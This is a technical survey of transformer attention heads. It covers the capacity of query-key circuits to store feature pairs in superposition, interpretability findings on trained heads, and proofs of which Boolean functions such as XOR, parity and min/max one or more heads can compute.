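As before, we add up qᵢkᵢᵀ over all |B| pairs on the list. The sum can have a rank as high as 768, which is too much for a head with 64 dimensions, so we project every key direction onto a random 64-dimensional subspace. Because 64 is one twelfth of 768, the projection keeps about one twelfth of each vector's squared length, and the dot product of a key direction with its own projection is about 1/12. We multiply the projected vectors by 12 to bring it back to about 1. The resulting matrix has rank at most 64, and a listed pair still scores about 1.

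To find the error, take a destination and a source that each hold one feature, neither of them on the list. Their score should be 0, but every listed pair adds the product of two accidental overlaps. On the query side the overlap is about 1/√768. On the key side, the projected and rescaled vector has length √12, so the overlap is √12/√768 = 1/√64, or 0.125. The product of the two is about 0.0045. If the errors from different pairs are independent, they add in squares:

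noise ≈ √( |B| / (d_resid · d_head) )

where d_resid is the dimension of the stream and d_head that of the head. The last column of the table assumes that the noise is roughly normally distributed.

| Pairs on the list | Noise | Chance that unrelated features score above 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 0.036 | negligible |
| 490 | 0.10 | under one in a million |
| 2,000 | 0.20 | about 0.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.32 | about 6% |
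| 49,152 | 1.0 | about 31% |

The noise becomes as large as the signal at 49,152 (768 × 64) pairs, so a head's capacity is on the order of d_resid · d_head. Logarithmic factors reduce this somewhat, because the head's worst errors must be small as well as its typical ones. Since 768 × 64 is also the number of weights in the head's query matrix, Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni describe the capacity as roughly one pair per parameter.

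Adler gives a counting argument that no design could do much better on arbitrary lists. A head that can store any list of a given length needs a different setting of its weights for every such list. If each weight carries 8 usable bits, this head's query and key matrices together hold about 786,000 bits. With 50,000 features to choose from, that is enough for lists of about 46,000 pairs.

### How much of this survives in practice

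The table gives the noise when each position has one active feature. If the destination and the source each have ten active features, the noise is ten times larger, so 490 pairs are enough to produce noise as large as the signal. Even 64 pairs would give noise of about 0.36, while orthogonal features would give none. At this size, the construction beats the exact method only when very few features are active at each position.

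Half-matches cause larger errors than unrelated features do. When the destination holds the query half of a listed pair but the source lacks the key half, that pair adds an error of about 0.125. If the same query feature appears in 16 listed pairs, the error grows to 0.5. So each feature can appear in at most about d_head pairs, up to logarithmic factors.

The assumption that the errors are independent may also be wrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that the weights are drawn at random only once, so the same combination of features always produces the same error. The comment was about the post's constructions for other parts of the network, but it applies to attention too. If all the errors on some input had the same sign, the errors themselves would add, rather than their squares, and the noise would reach 1 at 222 pairs instead of 49,152. That is the worst case, but inputs in which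 related features occur together could come closer to it than random inputs.

Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni built the construction by hand to show how capacity grows as models get wider. By their rough calculations, interference is high in models a few hundred dimensions wide. They expect trained networks to learn similar arrangements with smaller errors, but they don't show that any network does. A later formal paper, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, develops the post's work on multi-layer perceptrons, which process one position at a time, but not its work on attention.

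### Blocks and copies

A list can be much longer if its pairs form complete blocks, where every query feature in a block matches every key feature in it. Each block needs only one rank-1 matrix, so a head with 64 dimensions can hold 64 blocks. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni estimate that, if half-matches are rare, each block can have up to d_resid/√d_head features on each side before the noise becomes too large. In our example, that is 96 features on each side, so each block covers 9,216 pairs and the 64 blocks together cover 589,824.

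This doesn't break the counting limit, which applies to arbitrary lists. Lists made of 64 blocks are a small fraction of all lists, so picking one out takes far fewer bits. The head also can't distinguish the pairs within a block, because they all raise the score equally. It has 64 rules of the form "any of these features with any of those", so the count of 589,824 pairs overstates how finely it discriminates.

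Heads that check for copies are a more useful special case. They attend to positions that hold the same feature as the destination, so their list pairs every feature with itself. W_QK can then be the projection onto 64 dimensions, multiplied by 12. A feature scores about 1 with itself and about ±0.125 with any other feature, however many features there are. With 50,000 random token embeddings, each token would score above 0.5 with only one or two others, so one head can check for 50,000 matches almost without error.

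The same trick works whenever a single linear map turns each query feature into its partner. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni give the example of a rotation that takes the feature for a married woman to the feature for her husband, though they doubt that real models store those pairs this way. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. It can use a version of the same match if an earlier head has copied each word into the next position.

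A head could even learn such a rule by memorizing examples. Each time training adds a pair matching a feature with itself, it adds fᵢfᵢᵀ to W_QK before the projection. As these random terms accumulate, their sum approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, which matches every feature with itself, including features whose pairs training never added. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni concede that "attend to whatever is the same" is then a simpler description of the head than a list of pairs. If most heads exploit structure like this, counting their pairs could mislead more than it helps.

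### Pairs a head can check for and pairs present at once

A head that can check for 5,000 pairs of features usually finds none of them in a given combination of destination and source. If each feature is present at one position in a thousand, independently of the others, a given pair is present in one in a million combinations. The average number of pairs present per combination is then 0.005, so the score is almost always 0 and occasionally 1.

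When several pairs are present at once, the score reflects how many there are but not which ones. The OV circuit can't recover which pairs were present, because what it moves doesn't depend on the destination, as with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay".

The number of conditions a position meets also affects how attention spreads. If the head multiplies its scores by 6 before the softmax, a position that meets two listed conditions gets about 400 times the weight of a position that meets one. Attention splits only between positions that meet the same number of conditions. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni say they aren't sure whether this is "a feature or a bug".

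Noise also makes a head divide its attention unevenly between positions that should tie. Suppose two positions each match one listed pair, through different key features, and both would score exactly 1 without interference. With 490 pairs on the list, the noise of 0.1 on each score makes the two scores differ by about 0.14. Multiplied by 6, this difference gives one position about 2.3 times the weight of the other, a split of 70 to 30. Keeping a typical split within 55 to 45 requires noise of no more than about 0.024, which allows a list of only 27 pairs. In this construction, a head that has to divide its attention evenly among its matches can therefore hold far fewer pairs than a head that only has to score a match above the rest. A trained head might reduce the problem by giving similar errors to positions that should tie.

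The construction covers only where the head attends. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni leave the OV side unfinished, partly because real heads often attend to a mixture of positions. Their account requires a few features that are either on or off, but a mixture could produce many features at intermediate strengths.

### Does softmax make counting unnecessary?

Another commenter argued that the post requires too much of W_QK. In this view, a head rarely needs to compute how many pairs match. Softmax acts roughly like an argmax, which picks out the highest score, so the head only needs to give the right position the highest score, which is far easier.

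The commenter's example is a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token, using only two dimensions. The n tokens of the vocabulary sit evenly spaced around a unit circle, and each token's point is both its query and its key. The dot product of two points is greatest when they coincide, so the correct token always gets the highest score, however large n is. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number puts nearly all the attention on the match. A third dimension can supply a default position, with a score just under 1, for the head to attend to when the text contains no match.

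The example ignores the limits of numerical precision, which would rule it out in practice for a large vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens on the circle, neighbours have a dot product of about 0.999999992, so a match scores only about 8 × 10⁻⁹ higher than the next closest token. Ordinary 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, too far apart to represent that gap. Even with exact arithmetic, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 760 million to widen the gap to 6. The argument still holds with a few more dimensions, which would spread the tokens out and leave larger gaps.

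The authors replied that they don't disagree about softmax. Their account makes most sense when the softmax strongly favours the highest scores, because the head then attends to whichever position matches the most pairs. If the head only had to identify the highest-scoring position, it could tolerate larger errors, but they estimate that this would change the capacity only by a logarithmic factor. They also want to allow for ties, where the head attends to a few positions at once, which requires more accuracy than identifying a single position.

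In their view, the circle works because each position holds exactly one token. If a position could hold several features, two features a quarter turn apart would add up to a vector pointing halfway between them, where a third feature lies, and the head could not tell the pair from that third feature. To prevent this, the overlap between any two features has to be smaller than one divided by the number that can be present together. That again requires nearly orthogonal directions, and therefore the kind of construction used in the post.

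The reply seems right about heads that match on several features at once, but the commenter's solution is enough for heads that match on token identity alone. A model could also keep each set of mutually exclusive features in its own small subspace and use the commenter's solution within each one. The authors see no strong reason why training would produce that arrangement by default.

*Contribution Weights* reports an average entropy for LLaMA-8B equivalent to about 14 effective positions, excluding the first token. This suggests that a typical head in that model doesn't select a single position as an argmax would, though individual heads may.

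### Dividing the same dimensions among several heads

Adler's capacity paper studies the same resource with a somewhat different task. A list contains m′ relations among m items, each of the form "this item should attend to that one". Given a context that contains some of the items, the model must identify which of each item's partners are present. The embeddings are fixed, and the budget is the total key dimension, meaning the number of heads times the dimension of each. A design that can handle every list of m′ relations needs a total of at least a constant times

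(m′ / d_resid) · log(m² / m′)

In the main experiments, every item has exactly one partner, so there is never a reason to attend to two places at once. Several narrow heads still did better than one wide head with the same total dimension.

The explanation comes from a construction in which each item gets a random string of +1s and −1s, called a signature. An item's key is its own signature, and its query is the signature of its partner. In a head of dimension d, the right partner scores d and any other item scores about √d, up or down. If the embeddings are orthogonal, a single head needs a dimension of only order log m. If there are more items than dimensions in the stream, the embeddings overlap, and the head can recover each item's identity only approximately. Every item then leaks into the signatures of others. For a head that serves a block of b items, the leakage is about

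(b / d_resid) · √(d · log m)

and it has to stay below a fixed fraction of d. One head that serves all m items therefore needs a dimension of order (m/d_resid)² · log m. If m/d_resid heads serve d_resid items each, their total is only of order (m/d_resid) · log m. With eight times as many items as stream dimensions, the single head needs about eight times the total.

Splitting helps only if the errors of the other heads don't simply add to the responsible head's score. If the model summed the raw scores of all its heads, they would be equivalent to one wide head. Adler analyzes two ways to prevent this. One takes the highest score across heads, and the other applies a softmax within each head and then adds up the attention weights. In the softmax version, a head that isn't responsible for the item at a destination has no strong match for it, so the head's attention from that destination spreads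 almost evenly over the context.

The experiments used 64 to 512 items in streams of 16 to 64 dimensions, trained the query and key matrices, and looked for the smallest total key dimension that recovered the relations almost perfectly. This minimum followed the predicted law closely:

minimum total ≈ 1.19 · m · log m / d_resid

with an R² of 0.944. The best number of heads rose with the ratio of items to dimensions, and the best heads were narrow, with a median of 11 dimensions. When Adler added a value channel and asked the model to retrieve a vector from the partner, a single head still failed with 64 items in 16 dimensions but was competitive when the stream had 32.

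The most realistic test used a full one-layer transformer, trained on 6,144 common tokens with the embeddings of GPT-2 Small held fixed. A fixed rule assigned each token a successor. Each prompt contained 16 slots, and each slot held the sum of two token embeddings. The model had to find the one slot containing the query token's successor and output the other token in that slot. Models with several heads became steadily more accurate as the total key dimension grew from 64 to 512. With one head and a total key dimension of 256 or more, some runs collapsed to nearly zero accuracy and the others levelled off at about 81%. Too many heads could also reduce accuracy, as when eight heads shared 64 dimensions.

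These results show an advantage for several heads, but they don't rule out storing the relations in a single head. Adler says that a single head's disadvantage applies to the signature construction, not to every possible design. The random-sum construction from the post can store m one-partner relations in a single head of dimension about m/d_resid, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same total dimension that Adler's many heads need.

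A single head faces a hard limit, because the rank of W_QK can't exceed d_resid however wide the head is. This may explain some of the failures in the small models. For 256 items in 32 dimensions, the fitted law predicts that a total of about 53 dimensions is needed, if its logarithm is natural, but one head can use only 32.

The rank limit can't explain the result with GPT-2's embeddings, where the stream has 768 dimensions. The formula from the random-sum construction gives noise of 0.125 for a single 512-dimensional head that holds 6,144 relations, or about 0.18 with two tokens in every slot. That should be low enough for accuracy well above 81%. The single head may have fallen short because it was hard to train, or because GPT-2's embeddings overlap in ways that random vectors don't.

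### Reading matches out of trained heads

We can use the singular directions of any W_QK to write it exactly as a sum of at most d_head rank-1 matrices, each with one axis for the destination and one for the source. We can therefore always describe the scores of a 64-dimensional head with at most 64 matches, but this description is useful only if those matches mean something.

If a head stored hundreds of random pairs in superposition, its singular vectors would not align with individual features. Each singular vector would blend many features, and a typical feature would have an overlap of only about 0.04 with any given one. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni acknowledge that their construction can be described in terms of singular vectors without mentioning superposition, but they argue that these vectors would have no simple interpretation. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*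 found signs of alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia, which fits a modest number of nearly orthogonal matches better than it fits hundreds of random pairs. Partial alignment is compatible with a mixture of the two, since a head could give its strongest matches their own singular vectors and blend the weaker ones.

*Progress on Attention*, an informal April 2025 update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an attempt to learn a head's matches directly, using a method called QK diagonalization. One encoder turns the head's query vectors into a set of query features, and another turns its key vectors into a set of key features. The two sets are paired one to one, and only paired features can interact. The method sums the resulting scores, applies softmax, and trains the encoders to reproduce the head's real attention pattern with few features active at once. In its simplest form,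 where each interaction has rank 1, this is close to testing whether a list of skip feature-bigrams can account for the head.

The team struggled to match the real attention patterns faithfully (a normalized squared error of about 0.25 or less) while using far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. In almost every variation, about 1,000 features related to induction accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and making the dictionary larger did not reduce the error. When the team trained on one head at a time, the remaining features were hardly ever active. When they trained on all the heads in a layer together, those features tended to cancel out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them.

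A thousand matches is many more than the 64 dimensions of a typical small head, but this is not necessarily evidence for superposition, because induction is a form of copy-checking, where one structured match can look like a long list. The features Jermyn and colleagues found included induction on surnames, on syllables that begin with C or K, and on words for directions. These could be separate matches or cases of a broader rule such as "find what followed something similar". The researchers suspect that a reasonable number of rank-1 matches may be unable to reproduce how attention patterns form, and they moved on to higher-rank matches. They also allow that the training setup may be the problem, and they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Their other main tool, the multitoken transcoder, reuses the original model's attention patterns and so can't explain where they come from.

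Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoided having to learn the matches. They first used sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Since a score is the product of a destination vector, W_QK and a source vector, it then breaks up into one term for every pair of features:

score(t,s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(t) · aⱼ(s) · (vᵢᵀ · W_QK · vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

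Here aᵢ(t) is how active feature i is at the destination, vᵢ is its direction, and the subscript j marks the same quantities for a feature at the source. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features account for a head's score.

In one example, Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model continues with "Sue". In the heads responsible, "Mary" features at the destination interact with "token after Mary" features at the source, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", are weak. A rank-1 match would give all four combinations sizeable scores, as in the two-by-two block earlier, so the interactions between these features must have a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this a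 great simplification, because they see several other interactions contributing, including a general tendency to attend to names.

This is evidence that a real head can have several matches at once. But both matches point to the same token, "Sue", so the head adds them into one score and doesn't have to divide its attention between them.

Some of their experiments also tested whether the matches affect the model's output. In a simpler prompt, the model completes a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally". The team picked the heads most involved, between 3% and 10% of all heads, and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only when calculating those heads' scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They needed to change so many heads partly because other heads seem to compensate. When they froze the attention patterns of the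 remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

In another case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. What the team calls concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the destination side of these heads' scores changed where both groups attended and flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones. There, features for numbers five apart interacted with features for "5".

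The concordance and discordance heads may use a more general rule than separate checks for the colours of fruit and the gaps between numbers. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. A matrix that matches every feature with itself has only positive eigenvalues, so the concordance heads may contain a broad check for whether two things fit together, somewhat like the copy-checking heads in the theory.

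The decomposition explains one score on one prompt, so it shows which pairs were active there but not how many the head could detect across all texts. It also explains scores rather than attention weights, and each weight also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores by hand, including the pairs that lower them, but they have no automatic way to find the pairs that kept a head from attending somewhere else.

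## Which tasks can one head provably not combine?

Even a head whose scores pick out exactly the right positions can't combine their contents in every way. Suppose a model reads two bits, x₁ and x₂, followed by an equals sign, where it should output whether the bits differ. This function, called XOR (short for "exclusive or"), is 1 for the inputs 01 and 10, and 0 for 00 and 11. *How many attention heads do you need to do XOR?* (Viswanathan, 2026) proves with a few lines of algebra that one head can't compute XOR if the model reads the head's output linearly.

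### The proof for two bits

The destination is always the equals sign, so the head's query is the same for every input. The exponential of the score at position 1 therefore depends only on x₁, and we write it as w₁(x₁). We define w₂(x₂) the same way for position 2. The equals sign also attends to itself, and the exponential of that score is a constant, w₀.

A linear readout takes the dot product of the head's output with a fixed direction and checks whether the result exceeds a threshold θ. Let u₁(x₁) be the dot product of that direction with the vector the head moves from position 1, and define u₂(x₂) and u₀ likewise. The readout is then

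[w₁(x₁)u₁(x₁) + w₂(x₂)u₂(x₂) + w₀u₀] / [w₁(x₁) + w₂(x₂) + w₀]

The denominator is positive, so we can multiply both sides of "readout > θ" by it and move everything to the left. The condition becomes G(x₁, x₂) > 0, where

G(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + c

with g₁(x₁) = w₁(x₁) · (u₁(x₁) − θ), the same for g₂, and c = w₀(u₀ − θ). No term depends on both bits, and so

G(0,0) + G(1,1) = g₁(0) + g₁(1) + g₂(0) + g₂(1) + 2c = G(0,1) + G(1,0)

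To compute XOR, G must be positive for 01 and 10, which makes the right side positive. It must also be zero or negative for 00 and 11, which makes the left side zero or negative. The two sides are equal, so G cannot compute XOR.

The proof doesn't depend on the head's dimension, numerical precision or attention pattern. Uniform attention is enough for any yes-or-no decision that a head can make this way. If a head attends equally to all three positions and its vectors have readings g₁, g₂ and c, its output has the same sign as G.

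### AND, OR and a limit on doing both

A single head can easily compute AND, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. The head attends to any 0 in the input, and to the equals sign if there is none. Suppose a 0 scores 0, the equals sign scores −5, and a 1 scores −10. If the equals sign's vector has a reading of 1 and the bits' vectors have readings of 0, the readout is the weight on the equals sign. That weight is 0.987 for the input 11, about 0.007 when there is one 0, and about 0.003 when there are two.

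Sharp attention helps here by widening the gap between the two answers. With ten bits, the same scores give 0.94 when every bit is 1 and 0.007 when one is 0. A head that averages evenly over the ten bits and the equals sign can also compute AND, but a single 0 changes its output by only 1/11, so interference could more easily flip the answer.

Now suppose a head averages evenly over the two bits and the equals sign, where each 1 contributes 1 and everything else contributes 0. Its output is 0, 1/3 or 2/3, depending on how many 1s there are. A threshold of 1/6 gives OR (at least one bit is 1), and a threshold of 1/2 gives AND (both bits are 1). Two readouts can therefore compute OR and AND from the same head at the same destination.

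But the head can't write AND and OR as two clean features. XOR equals OR minus AND, so if linear readouts could recover both values with error below 1/4, subtracting the AND readout from the OR readout would give XOR with error below 1/2, and a threshold would then recover XOR exactly. The counting head reaches this limit exactly. Half the count minus 1/4 approximates AND with an error of 1/4 on every input, and half the count plus 1/4 does the same for OR.

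### Why a second head helps

In Viswanathan's construction for XOR, one head gives every 0 token a score of 1, and the other gives every 1 token a score of 1. All other scores are 0. Each head writes a signal only from the tokens it scores 1, and the readout adds the two signals. For the input 01, each head puts e/(e + 2), or about 0.58, of its weight on its own token, for a total of 1.15. For 00, one head puts 0.84 of its weight on the two 0s and the other writes nothing, so a threshold of 1 separates the two inputs.

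This works because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so adding a second 0 raises the head's output only from 0.58 to 0.84. If heads didn't normalize their weights, the second 0 would double the output, and 00 would give the same total as 01. Every head's output would then be a sum with one term per position, and no number of such heads could compute XOR with a linear readout. The competition for attention that weakened "red" in the "old red car" example makes XOR possible here.

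The two heads must have different attention patterns, since heads with identical patterns are equivalent to one head whose W_OV is the sum of theirs.

### One more head for each bit

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, extend the result to any number of heads. Their model has a single attention layer and no multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Its input is n bits followed by a fixed query token, and a linear readout at the query token gives the output, 0 or 1. The head complexity of a function is the smallest number of heads that can compute it in this model.

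Rajaraman and colleagues' main example is parity, the task of determining whether the number of 1s is odd. XOR is parity for two bits. They prove that parity for m bits needs exactly m heads.

The proof that k heads can't handle k + 1 bits starts with the sum of the heads' contributions to the readout. Each contribution is a fraction like the one in the XOR proof, and multiplying the sum by all k denominators gives an expression F with the same sign. When we expand F, every term is a product of k factors, each of which depends on at most one bit. So there is at least one of the k + 1 bits that each term does not depend on.

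Next, we evaluate F on every possible input, add the values for odd inputs and subtract those for even ones. If a term doesn't depend on some bit, flipping that bit leaves the term's value unchanged but switches the input between odd and even. The term's contributions therefore cancel in pairs, so the total is zero. But if the model computed parity correctly, F would be positive on every odd input and at most zero on every even one, so the total would be positive.

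The matching construction lets c be the number of 1s and gives head j the denominator c + j. The sum of k such fractions can change sign each time c increases by one, up to k. The margins are very uneven. With ten heads, the formula gives a readout of 0.18 when no bit is 1, but the readout's magnitude is only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ when seven bits are 1. A small amount of interference would reverse the second answer, so a trained model probably could not use this solution for ten bits.

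Adding dimensions or precision can't make up for a missing head, because the proof puts no limit on either. The number of useful dimensions is also limited, because the answer depends only on the dot products between the token vectors and two vectors per head, one that sets the scores and one that reads the content. If 12 heads can compute a yes-or-no function, they can do it with an embedding of at most 25 dimensions, given exact arithmetic. For L possible answers instead of two, this limit becomes 12L + 1, so extra dimensions may let a layer serve more readouts. A finite number of bits per weight is also always enough, although the bound on that number is exponentially large.

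With 2ⁿ heads, the layer can compute every function of n bits, because each function is a weighted sum of ANDs (XOR, for instance, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) and each AND takes one head. Almost all functions need nearly that many heads, on the order of 2ⁿ/n². Roughly 4kn numbers describe everything k heads do in this model, and with fewer heads that is too few numbers to specify most of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions. For 20 bits, 2ⁿ is about a million and 2ⁿ/n² is about 2,600, before an unknown constant factor, while parity needs only 20 heads. This is a counting argument, and Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether any natural function is this hard.

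(Extra heads also cost time: Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, show that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, running many heads together takes about as long as running each one separately.)

### Where the answer has to appear

These proofs require a fixed query. If the destination holds one of the bits, a single head can compute XOR. Suppose the head gives the other bit's position a score of 5 if the bits differ and −5 if they match, and gives the destination a score of 0. If the other position's value is 1 and the destination's is 0, the output is 0.993 when the bits differ and 0.007 when they match. The discordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found respond to mismatches in a similar way.

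The improvement is small for longer inputs. If the destination's bit is held constant, the query is fixed and the other m − 1 bits can vary, so computing the parity of m bits still takes at least m − 1 heads.

A task called endpoint selection has the same weakness. The input contains two tokens and a selector, and the model must output whichever token the selector indicates. A single head can't do this at a separate query token, even with unlimited width, but two narrow heads can. Hsu and Xu point out that the impossibility disappears if the model answers at the selector's own position. The selector then sets the query, so the head can attend to the indicated token.

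Rajaraman and colleagues also apply their argument to induction. In their one-layer model, k heads can't follow a chain of k + 1 induction steps, where each step starts from the token found in the previous step. This fits the common view that chains of lookups need several layers.

### Minimum and maximum

Hsu and Xu's result concerns finding the smallest and largest numbers in a list, two tasks that require opposite attention patterns. The list has n whole numbers from 1 to M. To find the minimum, a head can score smaller numbers much higher than larger ones, so the smallest number present takes nearly all the attention. The head then moves a code for that number, a string of about 8 ln M entries, each +1 or −1, and a linear readout identifies the code. Reversing the scores gives the maximum. Two heads can therefore do both tasks with few dimensions and little precision.

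A single head has only one set of scores. If it gives larger numbers more attention, the minimum is hard to find. In a list of n numbers with one 3 and the rest 8s, the 3 gets at most 1/n of the weight, but the readout must still detect it. The vector for 3 therefore has to stand out strongly from the vectors for all larger numbers. If the head favours smaller numbers instead, the maximum is hard to find for the same reason.

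Mixing the two preferences doesn't avoid the problem. A classical theorem by Erdős and Szekeres guarantees that any assignment of weights to M numbers contains a run of about √M of them, not necessarily adjacent, along which the weights only rise or only fall. Along that run, one of the two tasks needs nearly every vector to stand out from the others. Fitting many such vectors into few dimensions requires either long vectors or finely graded entries. Hsu and Xu prove that

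d · (1 + p + log₂ ℓ) ≥ min( ⌊1 + √(M − 1)⌋, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ )

where d is the number of dimensions the head writes, p is the number of bits after the binary point in each entry, and ℓ is the greatest length a vector may have.

| Length of list | Largest possible number | Right side of the bound | Dimensions for one task alone | Value of 1 + p + log₂ ℓ needed to do both tasks in those dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
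| 2,001 | one million | 1,000 | 111 | at least about 9 |
| 200,001 | ten billion | 100,000 | 185 | at least about 540 |

For a list of 2,001 numbers, the bound is only about 9 bits of range and precision, which ordinary 16-bit numbers can provide. A head could need more than this, but the theorem rules out a head of practical size only for much longer lists.

A single head can also do both tasks with even attention if it has far more dimensions, M in total, with one for each possible number. Its output then records how often each number occurs, and linear readouts with steeply graded weights can find the smallest and largest.

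### What a nonlinear readout changes

The restriction to linear readouts is reasonable for some parts of a transformer. In an attention-only model, later layers and the final predictions read the residual stream through linear maps, apart from normalization and softmax. Researchers who look for features as directions in activation space also rely on linear readouts. But most language models have an MLP after each attention layer, and an MLP can easily extract XOR from one head. If c is the number of 1s, then

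XOR = max(0, c) − 2 · max(0, c − 1)

which takes two neurons of the common ReLU type, each computing the larger of zero and a weighted sum. The counting head had the information all along, but in a form that no single threshold could use.

For longer inputs, a more complex readout can substitute for heads at a fixed rate. Hsu and Xu consider readouts that compute a polynomial of degree D from the combined output of H heads and then check its sign. They prove that parity for n bits requires

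D × H ≥ n

and that every combination satisfying this is enough. Twelve bits therefore need 12 heads with a linear readout, 4 heads with a cubic one, or a single head with a polynomial of degree 12. The constructions need very few dimensions, no more than three for the 4 heads with a cubic readout. Hsu and Xu extend the result to every function that depends only on the number of 1s, replacing n with the lowest degree of polynomial whose sign gives the right answer. That degree is n for parity but only 1 for AND, OR or a majority vote.

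Hsu (2026) proves similar bounds for more general readouts in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, using a model where the destination holds one of the bits. If the readout is a ratio of two polynomials of degree at most p, then the number of heads times p must be at least n/4. For an MLP with ℓ layers of m ReLU neurons, the number of heads times m^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to n. This holds when the depth is fixed, the weights and head outputs are bounded, and the margin between the two answers doesn't shrink too quickly as n grows.

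These bounds allow a single head to compute parity if the MLP grows with the input. An MLP with one hidden layer of about n neurons can convert the number of 1s in n bits into their parity. Language models have thousands of neurons in each MLP, so the bounds don't rule out parity on a few hundred bits. Parity may be harder to learn than to compute, because the correct answer flips whenever the number of 1s changes by one.

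No one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity for inputs of every length, so at least two layers are needed. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) proves this by counting the bits in an input that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, all n bits do. In a fixed one-layer transformer, the average count grows only about as fast as √n, apart from logarithmic factors. The paper also gives a four-layer construction for parity that uses ordinary softmax attention and avoids several impractical assumptions of earlier constructions. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) had already given a three-layer construction with a fixed number of dimensions.

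More layers can also break the XOR proof's assumption that each position's contribution depends only on its own bit. If earlier layers have already combined the two bits at one position, as with the feature for red cars, the final head only has to move the answer.

Hsu and Xu say it isn't clear whether nonlinear readouts can avoid their bound on dimension and precision for the minimum and maximum, but they prove a minimum steepness for such readouts. For any single head, there are two lists of n items that differ in only one item and have a different minimum or maximum, yet the head's outputs for them are no further apart than 1/n of the greatest distance between any two of its vectors. To tell two such lists of 1,000 items apart with an error of at most 0.1, the readout's steepness times that greatest distance must be at least 800. An MLP can achieve this with large weights, but these also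 amplify interference.

### Tolerating some errors

In the impossibility proofs, a head fails if it gets even one input wrong. A language model can tolerate occasional mistakes, and the number it would make depends on how often each feature is present. The table below compares random bits with sparse ones for parity at a fixed query token. In the last column, the head computes OR instead of parity, and each bit is independently 1 with probability 1%.

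| Bits | Heads needed to be right on every input | Best accuracy of one head with a linear readout, random bits | Accuracy of OR, sparse bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 10 | 62% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 100 | 54% | 80% |

On random bits, one head does little better than guessing once the input is long. On two sparse bits, OR is wrong only when both are 1. Always answering 0 would be right on 98%, 91% and 57% of the sparse inputs in the three rows, and OR is right more often in every row. So a single head can come very close to a function it provably can't compute, as long as the features are rare and several of them seldom occur together.

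## What do small trained models do when they have more tasks than heads?

The impossibility proofs concern the best weights a head could have, which training may not find. To see what training does find, researchers have trained very small transformers on tasks that seem to need more heads than the models have, then examined the models' internals.

### Rules that share a source token

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal notes meant to be read like remarks at a lab meeting, describes one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The skip-trigrams all started with the same token. For example, "0 earlier, 1 now" might predict 4, while "0 earlier, 2 now" might predict 5.

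As with "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", a single head can't follow both rules, because the information it moves from 0 doesn't depend on the current token. Anthropic calls such rules OV-incoherent.

Giving each rule its own head would solve the problem. When there were more rules than heads, the trained models instead spread each rule over at least two heads. The team interpreted this as superposition across heads and warned that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

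The table below gives a hand-built example of how two heads could hold three rules. The numbers are logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. A head that doesn't attend to 0 attends to some other position and writes nothing.

| Current token | Heads that attend to 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First | 3 | −3 | 2 |
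| 2 | Second | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | Both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model needs both heads to apply the third rule. If we delete the second head, the model predicts 4 instead of 6 after token 3. Each head has one-hot attention throughout, so the heads can share a rule without spreading their attention over several tokens.

Two months later the team had a different explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) describes an algorithm that lets two heads follow a large number of these rules with no error at all. The first head always attends to the current token and predicts whatever would follow if 0 had appeared. The second head attends to 0 if it can find one, and otherwise to the current token, where it writes the exact opposite of the first head's prediction. With 1 as the current token, the logit of 4 might look like this:

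| | 0 appeared earlier | 0 did not appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First head | +10 | +10 |
| Second head | 0 | −10 |
| Total | 10 | 0 |

A 0 anywhere in the text draws the second head's attention weight away from the current token, which switches off the cancellation. If the 0 gets 99% of the weight, the remaining 1% cancels only 0.1 of the 10.

Adding another rule of this kind doesn't require another head, because the two existing heads can each store one more pairing of current token and next token. The dimension of W_OV therefore sets the limit, as it does for copying heads. The first head may be necessary only because these models have trivial embeddings. In a model with learned embeddings, the current token can raise the logit of 4 directly through the residual stream, and a single head could do the cancelling.

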